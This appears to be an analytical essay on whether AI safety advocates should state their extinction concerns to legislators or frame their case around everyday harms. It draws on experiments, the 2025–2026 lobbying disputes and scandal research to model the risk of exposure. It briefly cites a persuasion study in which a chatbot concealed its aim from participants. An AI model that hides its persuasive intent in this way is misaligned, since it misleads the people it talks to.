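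| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible. In the table, only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public discussion of the two kinds of risk shouldn't be "either-or."

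This mildly supports candor, since hearing about extinction probably won't make a legislator care less about hospitals. But participants read news headlines, and nobody asked them what they thought of a person who held these views.

Participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, though about equally serious if they happened. That could explain why the message about extinction did badly in the message test. It also suggests that a skeptical legislator would question the adviser's view of how likely existential risks are more than her view of how serious they would be.

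Both studies may be out of date. Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting data in June 2024, and Trippenbach and colleagues finished in October 2025. People have had much more experience with AI since then.

### The case for starting with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues also make a detailed case for moderated framing. They begin by noting that most people support regulating AI but rank it well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that insiders and lobbyists have the most influence over policy when the public isn't paying attention, so advocates need to make AI matter to voters.

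The paper gives three reasons why extinction warnings won't do that: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These are inferences from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to messages about AI.

Their evidence from Google searches is suggestive. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement in 2023 calling extinction from AI a global priority. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicide after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Coverage of his death apparently raised public interest in regulation more than years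 of warnings had, although people who search for a topic don't necessarily go on to campaign about it.

The last step in Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is that laws written for everyday harms can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A scandal about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which could all help with more dangerous systems later. The researchers think campaigners would have to connect each harm to broader reforms, because legislators might otherwise stop at age limits for chatbots.

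An advocate could run into trouble over the age limits. Suppose a mother joins a campaign because she wants chatbots kept away from her son. If the legislature offers an age limit, she has won. But the organizers, who are mainly worried about extinction, consider it a shallow fix and want to keep fighting. She may then suspect that they were using her, even though they did care about her son.

Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy under their own names, so they can't be accused of hiding it from people who read AI policy papers. Publication does less to protect a campaigner who relies on their advice, since the mother probably hasn't read the paper and a rival lobbyist could send it to her. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that industry might mobilize against such campaigns and call them a moral panic, but they don't estimate what would happen to trust if supporters learned why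 the organizers had chosen their issue.

### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. In a June 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged people who work on AI policy to say what they believe, and to say it often. He argued that listeners will treat worry about extinction as shameful if an advocate seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a sensible concern that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have also raised.

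If Soares is right, candid speakers lose some trust because they sound embarrassed, and they could avoid that loss by changing their manner. We can't check this with the message test, because its respondents read the statements and didn't see anyone deliver them. Researchers could test his claim by having an actor give the same warning confidently to some people and sheepishly to others.

Soares's own evidence is mostly personal experience, which may not be typical. People who agree to meet him usually know what he is going to say, whereas the adviser's legislator has agreed to a meeting about incident reporting.

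Trippenbach and colleagues single out the title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a message that may make people defensive. But their goals partly differ from those of Soares and Yudkowsky, who want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligent AI. No argument about jobs or hospital computers could justify that, so Soares and Yudkowsky would have to talk about extinction even if it polled badly. Advocates of audits or incident reports have other good arguments that they can honestly use.

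### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, two prominent people publicly questioned the motives of organizations that favored AI safety laws. One was David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. After Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks accused the company on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture is when a company gets rules written in its own favor. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this in a public statement, pointing out that SB 53, a California AI safety law the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

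The other was Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had posted that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53. Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that this raised questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

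Neither man proved that anyone had concealed anything. Sacks inferred a motive from what Anthropic stood to gain, and Kwon asked about a sponsor without showing that one existed. Both men also had their own interests, since the Trump administration opposed many state AI laws and Encode had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans.

Critics who want stricter regulation have made a similar charge. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm from automated systems. He compares AI executives with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by calling for more research. In his view, AI executives talk about the end of civilization to make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small, and to suggest that only they can control what they have built. He notes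 that executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, including Musk, didn't pause their own work. European leaders soon repeated the warnings, and the European Commission later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

This sequence of events fits a deliberate strategy, but it also fits executives who were sincerely worried and unwilling to stop alone. Kayser-Bril only speculates about how the executives arrived at such a strategy. Hoes and Gilardi's results are some evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract the public, but Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about politicians, whom they didn't study.

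In an October newspaper column, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) alleged a commercial motive for supporting AI regulation. The column argued that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

Sacks, Kayser-Bril and Doescher suspected companies of using safety as a cover for profit, and Kwon suspected a hidden sponsor. None of them accused anyone of secretly worrying about extinction, so the adviser wouldn't answer them by telling the legislator that extinction is her main concern. If he has read Kayser-Bril, he might even take it as a sign that she works for the industry. To answer that suspicion, she would have to tell him who pays her.

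An AI safety advocate may well face suspicion, because many people distrust AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 percent thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did. Listeners who don't distinguish an independent advocate from the companies may distrust her too.

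### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress and their staff. Three people who knew of the effort had told *Politico* about it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Unlike the earlier accusations, this was an exposure, with a document that anyone could read.

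Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes what the draft would do:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
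- The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would have to register with the department but wouldn't need a license, and AI companies could pay them.
- The law would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates thought this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Calvin, whose group Kwon had questioned a year earlier, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry." (His reaction is a reminder that independent advocates don't necessarily share the aims of a company that uses similar language about safety.)

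Several critics then drew conclusions about Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read as if business interests had outweighed the company's stated concern for safety. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the section on blocking models read the same way.

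Anthropic wrote the draft bill and circulated it privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it was based on a policy framework the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, so the company shared a version with a small number of congressional offices. Lobbyists routinely give legislators draft language, usually without publishing it, so the private circulation doesn't by itself show an intent to deceive.

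The more serious question is whether Anthropic asked for one thing in public and another in private. In June it had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. If the critics are right that the draft was weak, the company was privately offering to override state laws for less than it had publicly demanded. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording to match its framework better. So there was a mismatch, but it could have come from careless drafting, a willingness to compromise or a commercial motive, and the text doesn't show which.

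Anthropic's defense combined an apology for mistakes with a denial of bad faith. According to *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei wrote in December that the company shouldn't have made the document look like a complete bill and that the clause on state laws was too broad. But he denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He listed measures it would support, including mandatory testing and the power to hold back dangerous models, and said that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. Kim and colleagues' hiring experiments suggest that combining an apology with a denial is sensible, as long as the denial is true and no evidence emerges to contradict it. People can check the denial against the bills that Anthropic supports from now on.

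Amodei also defended the company's earlier approach as an attempt to get the strictest rules that were politically possible. Anthropic talks openly about catastrophic risk and, on this account, asks for less than it would ideally want. The adviser moderates her message differently, by asking for the law she wants but leaving out her main reason. An audience could object to either approach, but only the adviser leaves her listener with a false impression of why she came.

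The people most visibly angry about the draft were on Anthropic's own side of the debate. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, notes that the company had long been seen as the leading lab promoting safety. The adviser might face a similar problem with colleagues who read her email telling the legislator that she is only interested in hackers. They already know that she worries about extinction, so they would be surprised that she was willing to deny it.

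The episode can't show how much trust a company loses when somebody exposes its private lobbying. The reactions came from a small number of people who write or campaign about AI policy, and nobody measured their trust before and after the leak. They objected mainly to the content of the bill, so many of them would presumably have been just as angry if Anthropic had posted the draft on its website.

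### Suspicion of people who seek power

Richard Ngo argued while working at OpenAI that AI safety groups attract suspicion because of what they do, whatever they say about their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and prefer to hire people who share their concerns. Ngo doesn't consider this selfish, and he points out that nobody can get much done without some power. But outsiders can't easily tell these groups from self-interested ones, which would often take the same steps.

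He argues that society has strong defenses against anyone who seems to be accumulating power. People look at who would gain power from a policy, even when the arguments for it are good, because they know such arguments are often rationalizations. Sacks's attack on Anthropic fits this description. He judged the company's proposals by what they would do to its smaller competitors and gave no weight to its stated fears.

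Ngo's account implies that candor about extinction has limited value. The legislator could believe the adviser's stated motive and still worry about how much control her allies would gain over AI. Extinction is also a better excuse for taking control than hospital break-ins are. Ngo recommends that advocates put more effort into legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and building institutions that keep power from becoming concentrated. This favors openness, but for a different reason than Soares does. Soares expects plain speaking to persuade people of the danger, while Ngo thinks that informing people looks less like a grab for power than quietly placing allies in government does.

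He supports his claims with examples of backlash, such as criticism of billionaire donors and conspiratorial news stories about AI safety groups, but doesn't compare these cases with equally ambitious movements that escaped backlash. He also cautions that it is easy to overestimate the importance of bad publicity, and that trying to avoid it often does more harm than the publicity would. An advocate who hides her views only because she fears a hostile article may be making that mistake.

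None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to discover that an AI safety advocate had left out her main motive. Researchers could easily adapt Hoes and Gilardi's method to test this. Participants could read an advocate's case for an incident-reporting law, with or without a sentence about extinction. Some of those who hadn't seen the sentence could then read a news story quoting her essay. Asking all participants how much they trusted her and whether they supported the law would provide the comparison the adviser needs.

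## Estimating when candor beats strategic framing

The adviser has to decide what to tell the legislator before she knows whether anyone will expose her motives. She can't look up the chance of exposure, but she can work out how high it must be for candor to be the better choice.

### The break-even chance

Let U be what she gains by leaving out extinction if the legislator never finds out. Let C be what she gains by being candid, and E what she ends up with if she leaves it out and somebody exposes her. If the chance of exposure is p, strategic framing earns her this much on average:

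(1 − p) × U + p × E

Candor earns her C whether or not anyone digs up her essays. Framing is better when its average is greater than C, which happens when

p < (U − C) / (U − E)

The numerator is how much worse an advocate does by being candid than by leaving something out unnoticed. The denominator is how much worse she does if the omission is exposed than if it goes unnoticed. If candor works as well as silence, the numerator is zero and she has no reason to leave anything out. If she would do better even when exposed than by being candid, framing is the better choice however likely exposure is.

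In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, U was 12.6 points of persuasion and C was 6.3. Nobody has measured E on the same scale, so every value of E in the next table is an assumption. The C of 9.5 is also an assumption, about halfway between the two measured figures. This value represents an adviser who simply states her motive, whereas the chatbot's disclosure also revealed a plan to hide its aim.

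| Assumed effect of exposure | Break-even chance if C = 6.3 (measured) | Break-even chance if C = 9.5 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain survives (E = 6.3) | 100% | 49% |
| The gain disappears (E = 0) | 50% | 25% |
| The gain turns into a loss half its size (E = −6.3) | 33% | 16% |
| The gain turns into an equal loss (E = −12.6) | 25% | 12% |

Even the measured column is imprecise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of disclosure runs from about 4.4 to 9.2 points. If exposure erases the gain, the break-even chance of exposure could be anywhere from 35 to 73 percent.

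The disclosure hurt the chatbot about as much among people who already supported the policy as among people who opposed it. If that holds for the adviser, she shouldn't assume that candor will hurt her more with an opponent of her bill. It may not hold, though, because the participants differed in their views of a policy, and she is worried about a legislator's view of extinction.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives a rough idea of E. After choosing a book, people could keep it or trade it for a $1 bonus. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and what the chatbot had been trying to do, and let everyone choose again. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most apparently stood by a choice the chatbot had influenced. The students who read front groups' press releases without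 a warning also seem to have kept much of their change of opinion after the groups were exposed. Both results suggest that E is above zero for persuasion, which favors framing. But choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and nobody with a competing interest was urging people to change their minds.

### The same calculation for trust and for votes

The break-even chance of exposure can be much lower when the adviser cares about trust. With the trust ratings from the land negotiation in *Artful Paltering* (5.05 for palterers before exposure, 3.20 after it, and 4.67 for honest buyers), it is about 21 percent. For buyers who lied outright, it is about 7 percent. Given the doubts about that study, these figures are illustrations rather than estimates of what happens when deception gains a speaker almost no trust and she loses a lot of it if exposed.

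The loss from candor isn't always that small. If the legislator reacted to the mention of extinction as patients reacted to the doctor's payment, the chance of exposure would have to be higher for candor to be the better choice.

Votes complicate the calculation because a legislator must vote yes or no. Suppose he will support the bill only if the adviser moves him at least 10 points. With the measured values, framing would win his vote and candor would not, so she would lose nothing by risking silence, even if exposure was likely. If he needs only 5 points, candor is enough, and silence only adds the risk of exposure. Knowing how close he is to supporting the bill is therefore more useful to the adviser than knowing the average effect of a disclosure.

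### How the risk builds up

A small yearly chance of exposure becomes a large one over a career. If the adviser has a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, her chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so her chance of exposure within the decade is about 40 percent.

| Assumed yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
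| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

If the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year, her cumulative chance would pass a break-even point of 25 percent in the sixth year, 33 percent in the eighth or 50 percent in the fourteenth. Nobody seems to have counted how often advocates' private motives come out, so she would have to guess the yearly chance.

The risk probably also changes from year to year. A rival has more reason to search her writing when the bill is close to a vote, or when she takes a prominent job. If she gives the cyberattack pitch to 30 legislators, any of the 30 might discuss it with someone who has heard her talk about extinction.

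### Laws that outlast an exposure

The formula treats exposure as equally damaging whenever it happens, but its timing matters a great deal. Suppose the legislature votes on the reporting law in a year. Only an exposure before then can change the vote, and the chance of one is 5 percent, which is below every break-even chance in the first table. An exposure three years later may embarrass the adviser without affecting the law, because opponents would need the votes to repeal it. She could therefore reasonably expect framing to help the bill but hurt her reputation.

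Legislators can still weaken a law after it passes. An agency has to write the detailed rules, and the legislature has to fund the staff who read the incident reports. A legislator who thinks the adviser tricked him can vote against the agency's budget or support an amendment that limits the law to attacks by outsiders.

Lost trust can also outlast the campaign. Suppose exposure erases her gain on this bill and she also loses the 6.3 points that candor would have won her in each of her next two campaigns. E is then −12.6, and the break-even chance of exposure falls from 50 to 25 percent. If the damage lasted as long as the distrust of liars did in the trust-game experiment, it would affect more campaigns and lower the break-even chance further. An adviser who plans to leave the field next year can ignore most of this damage, but her colleagues would still bear it.

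In this calculation, honesty also matters only as a means of getting results. If she thinks she owes the legislator her real reason, she should count withholding it as a drawback even if he never finds out.

### What exposure costs other advocates

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) explains how one person's conduct can affect how people treat everyone else in a group. People know only part of a stranger's record, so they also judge the stranger by how other members of the group have behaved. If they could see the whole record, the group's reputation wouldn't matter.

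In a 1993 working paper with the same title, Tirole imagined employers hiring agents who might cheat them. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists behave well only when a good record benefits them. Employers sometimes hear about past cheating, but an agent with a clean record may have cheated without being noticed.

The same reasoning applies to the legislator. Suppose he thinks that 80 percent of AI safety advocates are candid about their motives, and that he has a 50 percent chance of hearing about any advocate who isn't. (These numbers are invented.) If he has heard nothing bad about an advocate, he should be 89 percent confident that she is candid. If a series of exposures convinces him that only half of advocates are candid, his confidence in an advocate he has heard nothing bad about should fall to 67 percent. But if the exposures also convince him that he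 has a 90 percent chance of hearing about any advocate who hides her motives, he can be 91 percent confident in her.

A public record therefore helps an advocate who is candid about her motive and is a risk to one who leaves it out. When a journalist exposes a colleague's hidden motive, it is easier to distinguish an advocate who has said the same thing in essays, hearings and private meetings.

Tirole also showed how distrust can become permanent. Suppose everyone in the group cheats during one unusually tempting period. With their records spoiled, they have less reason to behave well afterward. Employers can't tell who is new, so they suspect innocent newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, opportunists who arrive later conclude that honesty won't benefit them, and they also cheat. A one-period crackdown doesn't break the cycle.

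This is only a warning about what could happen. Tirole calls the result an example rather than a general rule, and one exposed adviser is a much smaller shock than a period in which everyone cheats. A legislator can also find out when an advocate started her job. Still, if candid newcomers get no credit for candor, some may decide it isn't worth the effort.

### Whether scandals spread

Studies of political scandals show that exposure sometimes damages trust in other people but can also make them look better. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, had 32 German students rate politicians' trustworthiness from 1 to 11. Half of the students first named people involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. Thinking about the scandal lowered ratings of politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4. Ratings of three particular politicians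 who had not been involved rose from 4.9 to 5.6, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Their explanation is that remembering disgraced politicians makes politicians as a group look worse, because the group includes them, while a single named politician is compared with them and looks better. If this is right, an exposed adviser could make the legislator warier of AI safety advocates in general while improving his opinion of a candid one he already knows. Bless and Schwarz add that people might group a politician with the guilty ones if they have enough in common. A colleague from the exposed adviser's own organization would therefore be at greater risk of being grouped with the adviser than an advocate from elsewhere.

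Each group had only eight students, and the order of the questions mattered. Students who thought about the scandal and rated the three individuals before rating politicians in general rated politicians in general as more trustworthy. So the same exposure might help or hurt the field, depending on whether the legislator first thinks of a particular advocate he respects.

A larger study found both patterns to some degree. In *Political Scandals and Vertical Contagion in Multilevel Systems*, Larner, Johns and colleagues asked people in Scotland how much they trusted various officials to behave ethically. In March 2022, some of the 1,250 participants first read a reminder of "Partygate," the allegations that Prime Minister Boris Johnson and his staff had held gatherings that broke COVID-19 rules. The reminder reduced trust in British ministers and increased trust in Scottish ministers by a similar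 amount. In May 2023, the researchers reminded another group about an investigation into the finances of the Scottish National Party. Trust in Scottish civil servants fell slightly, trust in British officials did not rise, and most of the other changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The Scottish and British governments were political rivals, which may explain why one gained from the other's scandal. In AI policy, exposing an advocate might benefit industry lobbyists rather than other advocates. The legislator could decide that the lobbyist who sent him the essay is the honest one.

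The wider literature gives more reason to expect damage. *The Aftermath of Political Scandals* (von Sikorski, 2018) reviewed 78 studies with more than 54,000 participants, and Larner and colleagues interpret it as showing plentiful evidence that scandals reduce trust in people who weren't involved. More than two-thirds of the studies used student samples, though. *How political scandals affect the electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes) used surveys of the same 559 people before and just after a major scandal broke in Austria's 2017 election campaign. The scandal was particularly damaging among the candidate's own supporters, and those who knew a lot about it also lost trust in other politicians. An exposed adviser might therefore do the most harm among legislators who had been on her side.

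Advocates who work for nonprofits may lose more trust than those who work for companies. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) describes a double standard in which people punish nonprofits more harshly than companies for the same offense. Most of the experiments on exposed motives involved companies, so they may understate how much trust a nonprofit adviser would lose. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor anger at sexual harassment hurts charities even where abuse didn't happen*, Elvia Castro, who co-wrote a survey on the subject, says that donors' reactions to harassment at one charity extend to its cause and to the sector as a whole. Harassment is much worse than an unmentioned motive, however.

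If the adviser cares about her colleagues' credibility, she should include the effect of her exposure on it in E. If exposure erased her own gain and made each of ten other advocates one point less persuasive, E would be −10 and the break-even chance would fall from 50 percent to 28 percent. If exposure made the others look better instead, E and the break-even chance would both rise.

### One legislator or the public

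In the formula, p is the chance that the audience learns about the omission, which can be much smaller than the chance that somebody publishes it. The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows how large this gap can be. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and funds a lot of AI safety work. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

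Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism for FTX's collapse to damage. A comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* cites a survey in which 233 people had encountered effective altruism. Only 18 of them, or 1.1 percent of all respondents, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when describing it or how they had heard of it. The post says people working in policy were reportedly more alarmed, although one author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care.

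An advocate who writes op-eds for the general public may therefore survive an exposure that few of her readers notice. But the lobbyist can email the essay straight to the legislator. His staff can also look up the adviser in ten minutes, and he may work with her for years. With one influential person, p is higher and E is probably lower, and both changes favor candor.

### Omissions, lies and written records

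When the legislator asks the adviser whether extinction is her real concern, the question suggests that he has already heard something, so he is more likely to find out than she thought. She also loses less by telling him, since he already suspects the answer. If she says no, she turns an omission into a lie, which lowers E. So even if she had good reason to leave extinction out of her opening pitch, she may have no good reason to deny it when asked.

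Written records affect both the chance of exposure and how much damage it does. An essay on her organization's website is easy to find, but she can fairly say that she never hid it. A private email about which reasons to keep from the legislator is harder to find but much more damaging. Email writers also tend to overlook how many people will read what they write. If 20 colleagues have seen an email, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 18 percent.

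To compare the two cases with invented numbers, suppose the public essay has a 60 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would leave her with 3 points of her original gain. The break-even chance is 66 percent, so framing is slightly better. Now suppose the private email has only a 20 percent chance of exposure, but exposure would leave her at −25. The break-even chance is then 17 percent, so candor is slightly better. If she considered only how likely exposure is, she could choose wrongly in both cases.

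### Investigators who are already looking

In the fall of 2026, several news outlets investigated or criticized the networks behind AI safety campaigns. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic backed organizations warning about AI. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described critics' allegations of a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism."

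Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, shows that such investigators will look back about a decade. The article concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. To link the letter's supporters to effective altruism, the *Stanford Review* examined a forum account dating from 2015, a 2016 conference talk, past jobs and political donation records.

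An adviser with a similar paper trail should probably assume more than a 5 percent yearly chance of exposure. At 20 percent a year, her cumulative chance of exposure would pass even the 50 percent break-even point in the fourth year. However, these stories were mainly about money and affiliations, so an adviser who told every legislator about her fear of extinction but didn't mention her funder would still have left investigators something to find.

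Candor doesn't prevent accusations either. *Pacing the Frontier* stated its aim openly and acknowledged support from two nonprofits, but Wang still presents it as part of a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. Scribner reports that when prominent people urged slower AI development in September 2026 because of catastrophic risks, President Trump called it "a hoax." David Sacks said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

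If critics would do the adviser the same damage whatever she said, their attacks wouldn't affect her choice, because taking two points off each of U, C and E leaves the break-even chance unchanged. The attacks matter if they hurt candid speakers more, for instance because a legislator who agrees with Trump stops listening when he hears the word "extinction." Candor would then do her more harm with him, though growing public concern could make it less harmful with other legislators. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that critics of the administration's attacks consider them a distraction from that concern. The adviser may therefore face a different break-even chance in each office she visits, even though one leaked email could reach all of them.
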